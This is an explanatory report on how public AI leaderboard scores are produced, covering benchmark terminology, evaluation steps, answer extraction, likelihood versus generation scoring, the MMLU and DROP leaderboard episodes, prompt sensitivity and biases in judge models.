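# How a public AI leaderboard score is produced

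## What a leaderboard score is made of

A public AI leaderboard is a table that ranks AI models by their scores on one or more standard tests, called benchmarks. Developers cite leaderboard positions when they release a model, and buyers consult them. Regulators have begun to rely on benchmarks too. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that the European Union's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models carry systemic risk.

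A typical entry is one number next to a model's name. The number depends on the test procedure as well as the model, so two careful groups can give the same model the same questions and publish different results. Anthropic claimed that the Claude 3.5 Sonnet model it released in October 2024 scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks itself, gave the model the questions 16 times and got an average of 55%, plus or minus 3 points. It attributed the gap to evaluation settings but could not identify which ones, because organisations that publish scores often leave out their prompt and their temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are).

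### Terms

Eriksson and colleagues define a benchmark as a combination of test datasets and performance metrics that represents some task or ability, and that researchers share as a way to compare models. A dataset consists of items, each of which is one question or task, usually paired with a reference answer. The response is whatever the model returns, such as a letter, an essay or a piece of code. A scorer turns the response into a grade. The scorer may be a simple matching rule, a suite of software tests or a second language model. An aggregate combines many grades into one figure. The most common aggregate is accuracy, which is the number of correct answers divided by the number of answers counted (the denominator). A leaderboard lists models in order of their aggregates.

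Terms vary between sources. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) maintains Inspect, a widely used evaluation harness (software that sends items to a model and scores the responses). In Inspect's documentation, items are "samples" and repeated attempts at the same item are "epochs". Other organisations call a single benchmark an "evaluation".

### GLUE, a case with few moving parts

GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), shows the arrangement in its simplest form. It combines nine English tasks from existing datasets, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another. A team ran its system on the test sentences and uploaded the predictions to the GLUE website, where a script compared them with the correct labels. Eight of the tasks asked for a class label and one for a similarity score, so nobody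 had to find an answer in a passage or decide whether an unusual wording was correct.

The organisers fixed the metrics too. Most tasks used accuracy, and a few used correlations or a second measure alongside accuracy. Where a task had two measures, its score was their plain mean. The headline score was the unweighted mean over the nine tasks. The best baseline in the paper scored 33.6, 90.4, 81.2, 73.7, 73.3, 74.3, 79.8, 58.9 and 65.1, which gives 70.0. Because the mean was unweighted, one answer on the smallest task, a pronoun puzzle called WNLI with 146 test items, moved the headline score as much as 37 answers on QNLI, a question-answering task with about 5,400.

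The site limited each user to two submissions a day to keep teams from tuning their systems to the test. This protection was partial because only four of the nine datasets had privately held test data.

Even here, some choices affected the score. On WNLI, no baseline beat the 65.1 scored by always guessing the more common label, so Wang and colleagues entered 65.1 for all of them. They left the predictions unchanged on the development set, a separate batch of items with public labels. The baseline that averaged 70.0 on the test set averaged 67.3 on the development set, where it scored 22.5 on WNLI. Without WNLI, its average is higher on the development set (72.9) than on the test set (70.6).

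Later researchers have often reported the development-set figure, which is also called a GLUE score. *EmbBERT* (2025), a paper on a language model small enough for tiny devices, uses the development set as its test set because the official test labels are not public.

### The links between a task and a number

The models on today's leaderboards mostly answer in free text, and testing them takes more steps. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, uses the term "evaluation protocol" for the decisions about which items to include and how to format prompts, query the model and score its output. This report divides the process more finely and follows it through to publication, for a total of ten steps.

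1. Item selection. The evaluator picks a benchmark and decides which of its items to run. OpenAI ran 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure trouble.
2. Prompt template. This is the fixed wording and layout around every item. Epoch AI compared four public code libraries that run GPQA Diamond and found four different templates.
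3. Model settings. These include the temperature, the reasoning effort and the cap on output length. In the same four libraries the default temperature is 0 in one, 0.5 in two and 1.0 in the last. For a model that acts over many steps, the evaluator also chooses a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and limits.
4. Response. The model answers, usually over a network connection to whichever company hosts it. Its answers can differ from one call to the next even at temperature zero, NAAIMES warns, for instance because of the way a host processes requests in batches.
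5. Answer extraction. A program looks for the final answer in the text, often by matching a pattern such as "Answer: C".
6. Grade. The scorer marks the extracted answer, or the whole response if there is nothing to extract.
7. Treatment of failures. Some calls return an error, an empty message or half an answer. The evaluator can retry them, count them as wrong or leave them out.
8. Average. The evaluator combines grades over items and over repeats, and sometimes over several benchmarks into a composite index.
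9. Error bar. A margin beside the score expresses how far it might have moved by chance, for those sources of chance that the calculation includes.
10. Version. Maintainers revise items and graders. Companies also redirect a model's public name to a newer model without notice, which is why Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, want every score to carry the date of its run.

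There is no common standard for these choices. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in which the US standards agency NIST invited comments on a draft guide in January 2026, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

### Four items, four scores

Suppose a benchmark has four items and the instructions require a last line of the form "Answer: C". The model answers the first item correctly in that format and gets the second wrong. On the third, it reaches the correct option but writes "so it must be the third one". The fourth call fails with a connection error and returns no response.

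Strict extraction accepts only answers in the required format. Lenient extraction also recognises the answer to the third item. The evaluator must also decide whether to count the lost call as a failure or leave it out of the denominator.

| | Lost call counts as a failure | Lost call drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Strict extraction | 1/4 (25%) | 1/3 (33%) |
| Lenient extraction | 2/4 (50%) | 2/3 (67%) |

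The model's responses are the same in all four cells, and there is a reasonable case for each cell. Following a format instruction is a skill, and a program written to read "Answer: C" will break on anything else. But a mark lost on punctuation is of little use to someone who wants to know whether the model understands the science. A connection error looks like bad luck, which is a reason to drop it, but errors may not be spread evenly across items. If calls time out mostly on hard items, where the model writes at length, dropping them removes hard items from the test and raises the score.

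The gaps are smaller on a longer test, but they don't disappear. If a model answers 150 of 198 questions correctly and 8 of the others are lost calls, it scores 75.8% with those calls in the denominator and 78.9% without them, a difference large enough that it can change the order of a leaderboard.

Evaluators handle these cases differently in practice. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, Inspect's standard pattern-matching scorers mark a response in the wrong format as incorrect and keep it in the denominator, while Inspect excludes items that end in an error. The four-item test would then score 1/3, provided the operator had set the software to continue after errors, since by default the first error stops the whole run. The operator can also have errored items scored on whatever the model had produced by then, which UK AISI's *Handling Errors* recommends for tests in which a crash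 is itself a meaningful outcome. That would normally give 1/4. If a judge model (a language model used as the scorer) produces a verdict that the software cannot read, Inspect treats the fault as the judge's and leaves the item out of the denominator.

For scores on its public benchmarking hub, Epoch AI resolves errors before reporting results, except in pathological cases. When it compared the companies that host open models, it retried each failed call up to three times and counted it as wrong if it still failed, because it was partly measuring the hosts' reliability. If a bug affects only certain kinds of item, retrying gives those items extra chances at a correct answer. UK AISI advises evaluators to check afterwards whether the retried items scored differently from the rest.

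Strict answer extraction can push a score below chance. GPQA Diamond questions have four options, so random guessing scores about 25%, but Epoch AI recorded a mean of 15% over 16 runs for Yi-34B-Chat because the model failed to put its answers in the required form. A score well below chance is one of the few cases where a reader can suspect an extraction problem from the score alone.

### Who produced the entry

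Who ran the test largely determines how much of this an outsider can check. Leaderboard entries come from four kinds of source, and many public tables mix them.

When a developer reports its own model's score, it controls every step of producing that score. A reader usually sees the benchmark's name and the average score, sometimes the number of repeats and a few settings, and seldom the individual responses. The scores listed for rival models need as much care as the model's own. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In 8 of them, the developers had rerun the rival models under one setup. In 22, they had copied some or all of the comparison scores from other reports, so a difference between two models' scores might come from the models or from the test procedures. Eight of the 40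 reports included any third-party evaluation. Language models coded the reports for this study and no human has checked the coding, though the two main coders agreed fairly well on these questions.

Academic papers that introduce benchmarks also have gaps in their documentation. Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their audit after finding two scores for nominally the same model on SWE-bench Verified that were about ten points apart. After an afternoon of reading, they could not tell which one to cite. They graded twelve well-known benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on how fully each documented its runs. The papers for four older question-and-answer benchmarks averaged 0.66, and those for eight benchmarks for agents, which are models that act over many steps, averaged 0.38. Only two of the twelve papers gave full model settings. One auditor did the scoring in a single pass, so the figures are rough.

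When the organiser checks submissions, as in GLUE, it holds the test answers and applies one scorer to everyone, so an outsider can usually learn the metric, the number of items and the averaging rule. How much the organiser knows about the earlier steps depends on what people submit. GLUE took predictions, and its organisers had to trust each team's account of how it had made them. Other organisers have asked for the system itself. Google accepted packaged software for its Natural Questions benchmark and ran it. Its *User FAQ* limits how often a team may make an official attempt, to protect the test set. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran submitted models on its own computers and recorded who had sent each one. Submitters could still influence the prompt, since Hugging Face's *FAQ* offers them evaluation with a chat template, the markup that separates a user's turn from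 the model's.

The hidden test set is also returning through a government agency, NIST, which is setting up a voluntary programme to test submitted models on blind data. The first phase is planned for summer 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Secrecy keeps the test items out of training data, but it also stops outsiders from checking their quality.

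An independent evaluator runs many models through one procedure and has no model of its own to promote. Its entries usually show the most steps behind a score. Epoch AI, for example, publishes its task code and, for many runs, a log of every exchange with the model and how the scorer marked it. One mathematics benchmark's logs are offline because of copyright discussions, and for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, readers can see responses to only ten public questions. Epoch AI's hub also includes scores from outside sources, for which it has much less detail.

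The testing company Artificial Analysis lists the prompts, temperatures, repeats and scorers for each benchmark in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It retries a failed call up to 30 times, manually reviews any that still fail, and withholds results distorted by persistent failures. However, the rules for failures can differ between benchmarks in the same table. On an office automation benchmark, a task that ends in an error scores zero, while on a benchmark for reading long documents, every model's score is calculated out of a fixed 500 attempts. The automation benchmark also uses 657 private tasks, so readers can't see how the tasks were selected, even though nearly everything after that step is public.

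The last kind of entry is a rating from user votes. People see two anonymous responses to the same request and pick the one they prefer, so there is no reference answer and nothing to extract. The operator then fits ratings to the votes, so that a bigger gap between two models predicts more frequent wins for the higher-rated one. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* includes a test of this type in which models build a three-dimensional scene from a written brief. The rating depends on who voted, what they asked for and which opponents a model met. Outsiders can usually see the ratings and a description of the method, but they would need the individual votes to recompute a rating.

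## From 2021: prompt wording and answer extraction

Multiple-choice tests are among the simplest benchmarks to grade because each question has one correct letter. But evaluators can get a model's answer in two ways, and each has several versions that can produce different scores.

### Likelihood and generation

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In likelihood scoring, the evaluator uses these probabilities to find the most probable continuation of the question among the answer options, and counts that option as the model's answer. The model doesn't write anything. In generation scoring, the model writes a response one token at a time, and a program searches the response for an answer letter.

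An example question, "Why does the Moon have phases?", has four options: (A) Earth's shadow, (B) Clouds, (C) The angle between Sun, Earth and Moon changes, and (D) Its rotation. C is correct. The probabilities in this example are hypothetical.

Suppose the prompt lists the four options and ends with "Answer:". The model assigns probabilities of 0.20 to "A", 0.05 to "B", 0.30 to "C", 0.05 to "D" and 0.35 to "The" as the next token. An evaluator who compares only the four letters gets C, which is correct. If the model instead generates its most probable token, "The", a scorer that reads only the first token marks the item wrong. If the model generates more tokens, it might write "The answer is C", and an extraction rule that covers this phrase would find the right letter.

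The evaluator can also compare the probabilities of the options' full text. The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Software usually adds the logarithms of those probabilities instead, which ranks the options in the same order. The totals are negative, and the evaluator picks the option whose total is closest to zero.

| Option | Characters | Log-probability | Log-probability per character |
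|---|---|---|---|
| A. Earth's shadow | 14 | −5.6 | −0.40 |
| B. Clouds | 6 | −7.2 | −1.20 |
| C. The angle between Sun, Earth and Moon changes | 45 | −13.5 | −0.30 |
| D. Its rotation | 12 | −7.2 | −0.60 |

The raw totals give A, which is wrong. Each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so a longer option tends to get a lower total. Dividing each total by the option's length (length normalisation) changes the answer to C.

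EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization*, a 2021 post by the non-profit lab behind the widely used LM Evaluation Harness, compares several ways to make this correction. GPT-3's scores on most tasks came from dividing by the number of tokens. Models split text into tokens differently, so with this method two models that give the same text the same probability can get different scores. The harness instead divides by the number of bytes, which in plain English text is the number of characters, and calls the result `acc_norm`. EleutherAI's *Scoring & Metrics*, the current documentation, lists both `acc` (no correction) and `acc_norm` as defaults for multiple-choice tasks. One run therefore produces two accuracies, which would differ on the Moon question. A third measure adjusts for how probable each option is without the question, so that a common phrase gets no credit for being common.

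*Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* (2026) found that length normalisation often replaces a bias toward short answers with one toward long answers. This could happen because the last words of a long phrase are often easy to predict, which raises its average score. The paper proposes a rule based on an explicit assumption about how long answers tend to be.

### Three versions of MMLU

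These details led to a public dispute in 2023. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard ran the LM Evaluation Harness on open models, using four benchmarks. One was MMLU, a test of four-option questions in 57 subjects. Users noticed that Meta's LLaMA, the top model on the leaderboard at the time, had a much lower MMLU score there than in its own paper.

To find out why, Hugging Face ran eight models through three public implementations of MMLU, a test it describes in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* The implementations were the code from the benchmark's creators, which the LLaMA team had adapted; the version in HELM, Stanford's evaluation suite; and the version in the harness. All three put five solved examples before each question to show the model what an answer looks like, but their templates differed slightly. For instance, the harness added the word "Choices:" and left out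 an opening line that named the subject.

The scoring differed more. The original code compared the probabilities of the four letters. HELM had the model generate its answer and checked it against the correct letter. The harness compared the probabilities of the full answers, with each letter followed by the text of its option. These are the results for six of the models, in per cent:

| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness (January 2023) |
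|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

LLaMA 65B led under the first two implementations and Falcon 40B under the third. The original code and HELM agreed to within about 2.5 points on every model, even though one used likelihoods and the other generation. The harness was the outlier and the only one to score the full text of the options. It lowered the scores of the strongest models and raised those of the weakest. GPT-NeoX and Falcon 7B scored close to the 25% chance level on letters but reached 33% and 35% on full text. Perhaps they could recognise a plausible answer but had not learned to connect it to its letter.

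Part of LLaMA's loss may instead have come from a bug in the harness. In a Hugging Face discussion thread, users described a fault in how the harness split the question and answer into tokens, which put LLaMA models at a disadvantage. After two corrections to the code, one user got about 63 for LLaMA 65B and 49 for Falcon 40B. The harness column in the table may therefore reflect both the scoring rule and the bug.

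The harness's maintainers changed its MMLU code to match the original, and Hugging Face updated every model's score. Hugging Face did not consider the original method clearly best. Comparing the probabilities of only the four answer letters helps weaker models, because it rules out any other response. The method also cannot always be used on closed models, because the companies that sell access to them do not always reveal the probabilities.

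Use of the benchmark still varied after one library was standardised. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticised developers for still reporting MMLU scores obtained with non-standard prompting, citing a Google post about Gemini Ultra as an example. Stanford responded with a leaderboard that used simple, uniform prompts and published every raw prompt and prediction.

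The packages themselves also still differ. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) ran one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, through the LM Evaluation Harness, HELM and Inspect. The model's scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 22.7 on BBQ, a test of social bias. The packages scored different things. On TruthfulQA, for example, the harness scored the text of the answers and Inspect scored the answer letters. Each package also drew its own 300 items, so the study can't attribute the gaps to one cause.

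### The removal of DROP

Generation scoring also has faults, as Hugging Face discovered when it added a benchmark called DROP to the same leaderboard. DROP questions ask a model to find facts in a paragraph and then count, sort or calculate with them. The answer is a number or a few words. The main metric, F1, measures how many words the response and the reference answer share, and penalises extra words. If the reference is a single word and the response contains that word plus nine others, an ordinary F1 is 0.18 out of 1.

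Three weeks after the launch, most models had an F1 below 10 out of 100, including some that did well on everything else. Hugging Face's post on the investigation, *Open LLM Leaderboard*, describes two faults.

The first was in normalisation, which makes equivalent answers look the same before the comparison. The code converted numbers to a standard form, so a reference answer of "10" became "10.0", but it failed to recognise a number in the response if a line break followed it. If a model wrote "10", started a new line and continued with other text, its "10" was not converted, so it did not match "10.0" and the correct answer received no credit.

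The second fault was that the harness ended each response at the first full stop, so a model that was about to write "12.25" got only as far as "12". None of the models examined correctly answered any question with a decimal answer. The prompt also contained solved examples, and better models continued the pattern by giving the answer and then inventing the next passage. The harness kept everything up to the first full stop, and the extra words lowered these models' F1.

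Hugging Face tried cutting the saved responses at the first line break instead. The new DROP scores tracked the models' other results well, but this change could not restore text that the models had never generated. In 10% of cases, the response matched the start of a decimal answer but stopped at the decimal point. Many others ended in a number that might have been incomplete. A proper correction meant rerunning more than half of the examples, and the full leaderboard update had already taken eight years of GPU time. The harness had also followed DROP's official code very closely, so the benchmark itself needed a new scoring procedure before anyone reran it, and Hugging Face removed DROP from the leaderboard.

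A similar problem affected GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that joined the leaderboard with DROP. In a thread on Hugging Face, a user showed a solution that stopped at "divide by 3:" because the harness treated a colon as the end of the response. The user's own run continued to the correct answer, 52. Hugging Face replied that this was the harness's original design. The rule applied to every model, but it lowered scores more for models that put a colon before their calculations.

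Even the batch size, the number of prompts that a computer processes together, can change the score. Another Hugging Face user got a DROP F1 of 0.206 with batches of two and 0.146 with batches of eight. Hugging Face said it always used a batch size of one.

### Four prompts for GPQA Diamond

Likelihood scoring became less common as chat models replaced models that only continue text. According to the RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, evaluators moved toward asking the question without solved examples and letting the model write the letter of its answer. They then had to explain the answer format in the prompt, since there were no examples to show it.

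The four GPQA Diamond libraries that Epoch AI compared do this differently. A system message is an instruction placed before the user's request.

| Library | Required form of the answer | Asks for step-by-step reasoning | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness | None | Yes | None | 0 |
| simple-evals | Last line with "Answer:" and a letter | Yes | Varies by model | 0.5 |
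| gpt-oss | A letter, anywhere in the response | No | None | 1.0 |
| openbench | Last line with "Answer:" and a letter | No | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

Two of these libraries, simple-evals and gpt-oss, come from OpenAI, and they differ in every column. simple-evals also varies its system message by model. Most older OpenAI models get one short sentence, two Claude models get a long message, and reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before they answer) get none. In its own runs, Epoch AI asks for step-by-step reasoning, leaves the system message empty, and uses the provider's default temperature for every model, so the temperature differs between models.

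A single prompt used for every model may still suit some models better than others. Developers who choose their own prompts have an incentive to submit the best one they find. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) measured the effect of prompt choice on six embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search and sorting. One model rose from fifth place to third when it used its best prompts and its rivals kept their defaults.

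### Finding the letter

Artificial Analysis publishes its extraction rule for multiple-choice questions in full. Its prompt asks for a last line such as "Answer: A". If the entire response is a single letter, the software uses that letter. Otherwise it searches for the word "Answer", a colon and a letter, with or without bold or italic marks. If it finds none, it tries eight other patterns in this order:

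1. a letter inside a LaTeX box, the usual way to mark a final answer in mathematics;
2. "answer is B";
3. "answer is (C";
4. a letter and a closing bracket, as in "D) some answer text";
5. "E is the correct answer";
6. a letter at the very end of the response;
7. a letter followed by a full stop;
8. a letter followed by any character that is not a letter, digit or underscore.

If a pattern matches more than once, the last match counts, so a later answer replaces an earlier one. A response with "Answer: B" halfway through and "Answer: C" at the end is recorded as C. This works only when both answers fit the same pattern, because the software stops at the first pattern that finds a match. If a model writes "Answer: B" and then "Actually, the answer is C", the first pattern finds B, and the software never tries the one that would have found C.

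The later patterns extract answers that a strict rule would miss, but they also create false matches. If a response ends with "the enzyme needs vitamin C." and never names an option, the seventh pattern extracts C. The second pattern, as published, does not check that the letter stands alone, so in "the answer is clearly B" it captures the first letter of "clearly". No pattern can extract an answer from a response such as "so it must be the third one", which contains no option letter.

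With the LM Evaluation Harness, an evaluator can instead apply a strict and a flexible pattern to the same responses and report both scores. The gap between them shows how much of the result depends on format.

Strict extraction also pushed models other than Yi-34B-Chat below chance in Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond runs. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 averaged 15% and open-mistral-7b 13%. Unreadable responses score zero, so a model's score is the share of its responses that were readable multiplied by its accuracy on those responses. A score of 15% could mean that 60% of the responses were readable and the model did no better on them than the 25% expected from guessing, or that 43% were readable and it got 35% of them right. Distinguishing the two cases requires looking at the individual responses.

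Letter extraction now matters less for the leading models. Artificial Analysis still runs GPQA Diamond on new models, but it dropped the test from its main index in September 2026. None of the nine benchmarks in the current index uses these patterns, and several use judge models instead.

### Twenty-six configurations

*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) tested prompt wording, option order and scoring method together. Twelve open-weight models of 3 to 70 billion parameters each answered the same 3,679 four-option items in 26 configurations. The items came from MMLU, TruthfulQA and two other benchmarks. Twenty-four configurations used generation, with every combination of four prompt templates and six option orders, and the other two used likelihoods. The temperature was always 0, so random sampling could not explain differences between configurations.

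Gemma 4 31B scored between 31% and 89% depending on the configuration. Four of the twelve models ranked first in at least one configuration. One of those four, Mixtral 8x7B, ranked 11th in the reference configuration, which used letter labels, the original option order and generated answers.

Parupudi acknowledges that some readers will consider likelihood scoring illegitimate for chat models and would drop the two configurations that use it. Llama 3.3 70B won one of them by a single item and Mixtral won the other by three, which accounts for two of the four winners. Both configurations also leave the list of options out of the prompt, so the model cannot weigh the options against each other. Parupudi concludes that the scoring method matters more than wording or option order, but the two configurations behind that conclusion changed both the scoring method and the contents of the prompt.

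Without them, Gemma 4 31B leads 16 of the 24 generation configurations and Qwen3 14B leads the other 8. Most of these wins are clear, with a median lead of 181.5 items for Gemma and 98.5 for Qwen. Which model wins depends mainly on how the options are labelled. Gemma wins all twelve configurations of the two simplest letter templates, and Qwen wins all six with options labelled 1 to 4. The two models split the last template, which has letters and a longer instruction.

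Gemma's range shrinks as well, but it stays wide:

| Prompt template | Gemma 4 31B across the six option orders |
|---|---|
| Plain letters | 87.3% to 88.6% |
| Letters in brackets | 81.5% to 82.5% |
| Letters with a longer instruction | 74.2% to 75.2% |
| Digits | 52.5% or less in at least one order |

The last figure is an upper bound, because Gemma was not among the top two in that run and the second-placed model scored 52.5%. Gemma's score therefore differs by at least 36 points between the generation configurations, while changing the option order within each letter template moved it by only about one point.

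The 36-point drop when digits replace letters is more likely to come from the format rules than from a loss of knowledge. Parupudi capped responses at eight tokens and counted any response without a readable label as wrong. A model that began with a sentence, or gave a letter when the prompt asked for a digit, could be marked wrong even if it knew the answer. The parser could also credit a model by mistake. It converted the text to capitals before looking for a letter from A to D, so the word "a" could count as option A. Parupudi leaves separating wrong answers from unreadable ones to future work, so the results can't show how much of the drop is a format failure of the kind Epoch AI saw.

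This also affects Parupudi's strongest claim, that the data do not support any order between neighbouring models. On the items where each model's result was the same in all 26 configurations, five of the eleven neighbouring pairs had identical results and four differed on a single item. But one template that disrupts a model's format makes most of that model's items unstable, and only 72 to 336 items per pair met this condition. Near-ties on so few items are weak evidence that the models are equally good, and Parupudi does not claim that they are.

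Li and colleagues compared three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters under different prompts, temperatures and numbers of solved examples. They separated the results by scoring method, which makes it possible to check whether rankings change only because evaluators mix likelihood and generation scoring. On TruthfulQA, all 12 likelihood configurations ranked the models in the same order. For a given pair of models, up to 36% of the 36 generation configurations reversed the order that the majority gave. On XSTest, which measures whether models refuse harmless requests, generation alone produced all six possible orders of the three models. The prompt can therefore change the rankings of small models even within one scoring method.

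Scores varied much less when Epoch AI changed the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, an open reasoning model, on GPQA Diamond. The averages ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of the same implementation varied about as much. Epoch AI concluded that the prompt usually has a small effect on modern reasoning models in simple tests like this one. It also found that developers' GPQA Diamond scores matched those from independent runs, unlike the Claude 3.5 Sonnet result from 2024.

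The studies differ in several ways that could explain the contrast. Epoch AI set gpt-oss to high reasoning effort, so it could work through each question before giving a letter, while Parupudi's models had eight tokens. Parupudi also changed the labels and the scoring method. Test size matters too. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so six points is about 12 questions, and the standard error is large enough to hide a real effect of two or three points. On a test with 3,679 questions, one point is about 37 questions.

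Epoch AI's result therefore does not rule out a small prompt effect on reasoning models, and Parupudi's does not establish a large one for models with enough space to answer. Rerunning Parupudi's generation prompts on the same models with a longer response limit, and counting unreadable answers, would show how much of the gap comes from the original limit.

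## From 2023: language models as graders

A language model can match "so it must be the third one" to option C when extraction patterns fail. It can also grade a legal memo or a business plan, which previously took a human reader. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which popularised judge models, gives two reasons for using them: they can grade far more responses than people can, and they can explain their verdicts. It also reports that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. Later work built on that result, according to Ayyagari's *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026).

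Judge models are now a standard type of scorer in Inspect, alongside text matching and multiple choice. The operator can change the judge, its prompt template, its instructions and how much of the conversation it is given, as UK AISI's *Scoring* explains. Each of these settings can also affect the score.

### Three jobs

Judge models do three different jobs, and Artificial Analysis currently uses them for all three.

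| Job | What the judge compares the response with | Usual verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking an answer | A reference answer | Correct or incorrect | HLE-Diamond, 1,000 expert-level questions |
| Grading against a rubric | A list of criteria written for the task | Pass or fail on each criterion | GDP.pdf, questions about professional documents |
| Choosing between responses | Another model's response to the same task | First, second or tie | GDPval-AA, office tasks from 44 occupations |

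Checking an answer against a reference answer is the easiest task for the judge, which only has to recognise whether the two mean the same thing. With a rubric, an expert has already decided what matters, but the judge must find it in a long response. When the judge chooses between two responses, nobody has to define a good answer in advance. This suits tasks with many good answers, but it leaves the most room for the judge's biases.

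A benchmark can combine several grading methods. AA-Briefcase, a test of long business projects, uses rubric checks for facts that a judge can verify and comparisons for the quality of the analysis and presentation. A judge can also have more options than right or wrong. On AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test, the judge marks each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted, so a model can decline to answer without being marked wrong.

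### The Humanity's Last Exam prompt

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, published the full prompt for a judge that checks answers. Their benchmark has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. About a quarter are multiple choice, and the rest ask for a short exact answer. A program that compares text would reject many correct answers to these, because a model might write 0.5 where the reference has 1/2. Phan and colleagues therefore used o3-mini, an OpenAI model, as the judge. It receives the question, the response and the reference answer, and fills in four fields:

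1. `extracted_final_answer` is the final answer that the judge finds in the response. If there is no exact final answer, the judge writes "None".
2. `reasoning` explains whether the extracted answer matches the reference. The judge may discuss only meaningful differences between the two. It must not solve the problem itself or argue for a different answer.
3. `correct` is "yes" if the answers match, or if a numerical answer is within a small margin of error. Any inconsistency or ambiguity means "no". Accuracy depends on this field alone.
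4. `confidence` is a percentage copied from the response, because the tested models also have to state how sure they are. If a response gives no percentage, the judge enters 100. This field affects a separate measure of whether models know when they are likely to be wrong.

In Phan and colleagues' example, the reference answer is cos(π/n) / (2(1 + cos(π/n))) and the model's answer is cot(π/n) / (2 cot(π/2n)). The two are equal by a half-angle identity. For n = 3, both equal 1/6. The judge works through the identity and enters "yes". So even a judge that must not solve the problem sometimes has to do algebra, and it can make mistakes.

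The prompt doesn't define the size of the "small margin of error", so two judges could reach different verdicts on whether 3.1 is close enough to 3.14. The judge also sees the reference answer before it extracts an answer from the response. If a response mentions two possible answers, the judge could pick the one that matches, although the rule on ambiguity should prevent this.

Phan and colleagues used structured decoding, which forces the judge's output into the four fields so that software can read it. Without it, extracting the judge's verdict can also fail. In a pilot study, Ayyagari could not extract a verdict from about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's outputs, often because the model had repeated itself until it reached its length limit. Structured output removed almost all of these failures.

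A judge that follows these instructions also reproduces any mistake in the reference answers. Phan and colleagues had experts check samples of the questions, and from this they estimate that experts disagree with the reference answers to 15.4% of the public set. In biology, chemistry and health the figure was about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question. A disagreement does not prove that the reference answer is wrong, since reviewers sometimes missed a relevant paper.

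Some questions have more than one good answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a question about metal fatigue that requires assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer uses 10 million, but 1 million is an equally standard choice, and a model that chooses it gets no credit. The study started with 90 physics questions from the benchmark and dropped 11 because they had problems like this one or were ill-posed.

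HLE-Diamond is a cleaned-up subset of the same benchmark. Artificial Analysis grades it with the original judge prompt but a different judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, so readers can't tell which model was the judge from the prompt alone.

### Biases in comparisons

Early benchmarks that used a language model as the judge consisted of open-ended requests, most of which had no reference answer. MT-Bench has 80 two-part conversations, and the judge rates each response from 1 to 10. In AlpacaEval 2, the judge compares the tested model's responses to 805 requests with those of a fixed GPT-4 model. Arena-Hard does the same for 500 requests from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the response they prefer.

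Researchers soon found that judges respond to things other than quality. The MT-Bench paper tested for position bias using pairs of similar responses, made by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice. All three judges (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1) showed a strong position bias, and most favoured whichever response came first. The paper also described a bias toward long responses. It examined whether judges favoured their own responses, but there was too little data to tell.

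Later studies did find that third bias. Ayyagari cites 2024 work by Panickssery and colleagues showing that judges can recognise and prefer their own outputs. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found all three biases in judges that handle images as well as text. When researchers made a response longer without changing its meaning, the judges were even less consistent than when they changed the order.

Evaluators have a remedy for each bias, and position bias is the easiest to handle, according to *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024). The evaluator asks for a second verdict with the responses in the opposite order, which doubles the cost of judging. If the judge picks the first response both times, each model gets one win and the bias cancels out.

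Length control estimates how often a model would win if its responses were as long as its opponent's. AlpacaEval's official ranking uses this adjustment, and it can change which model ranks higher. In Ayyagari's data, three judges gave Qwen3-235B a higher raw win rate than Claude Opus 4.5, whose responses were 43% shorter. On the requests where each model's response was close in length to the baseline's, two of the three judges put Claude Opus 4.5 ahead. But Qwen3-Next-80B, which wrote longer responses than Qwen3-235B, stayed ahead of it after two kinds of length control.

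An adjustment for length cannot distinguish padding from useful detail, so it may also penalise a model for being thorough. *Judging the Judges* (2026) finds that length bias varies between families of judge models, and warns that a correction tuned to one provider's models may not transfer to another's.

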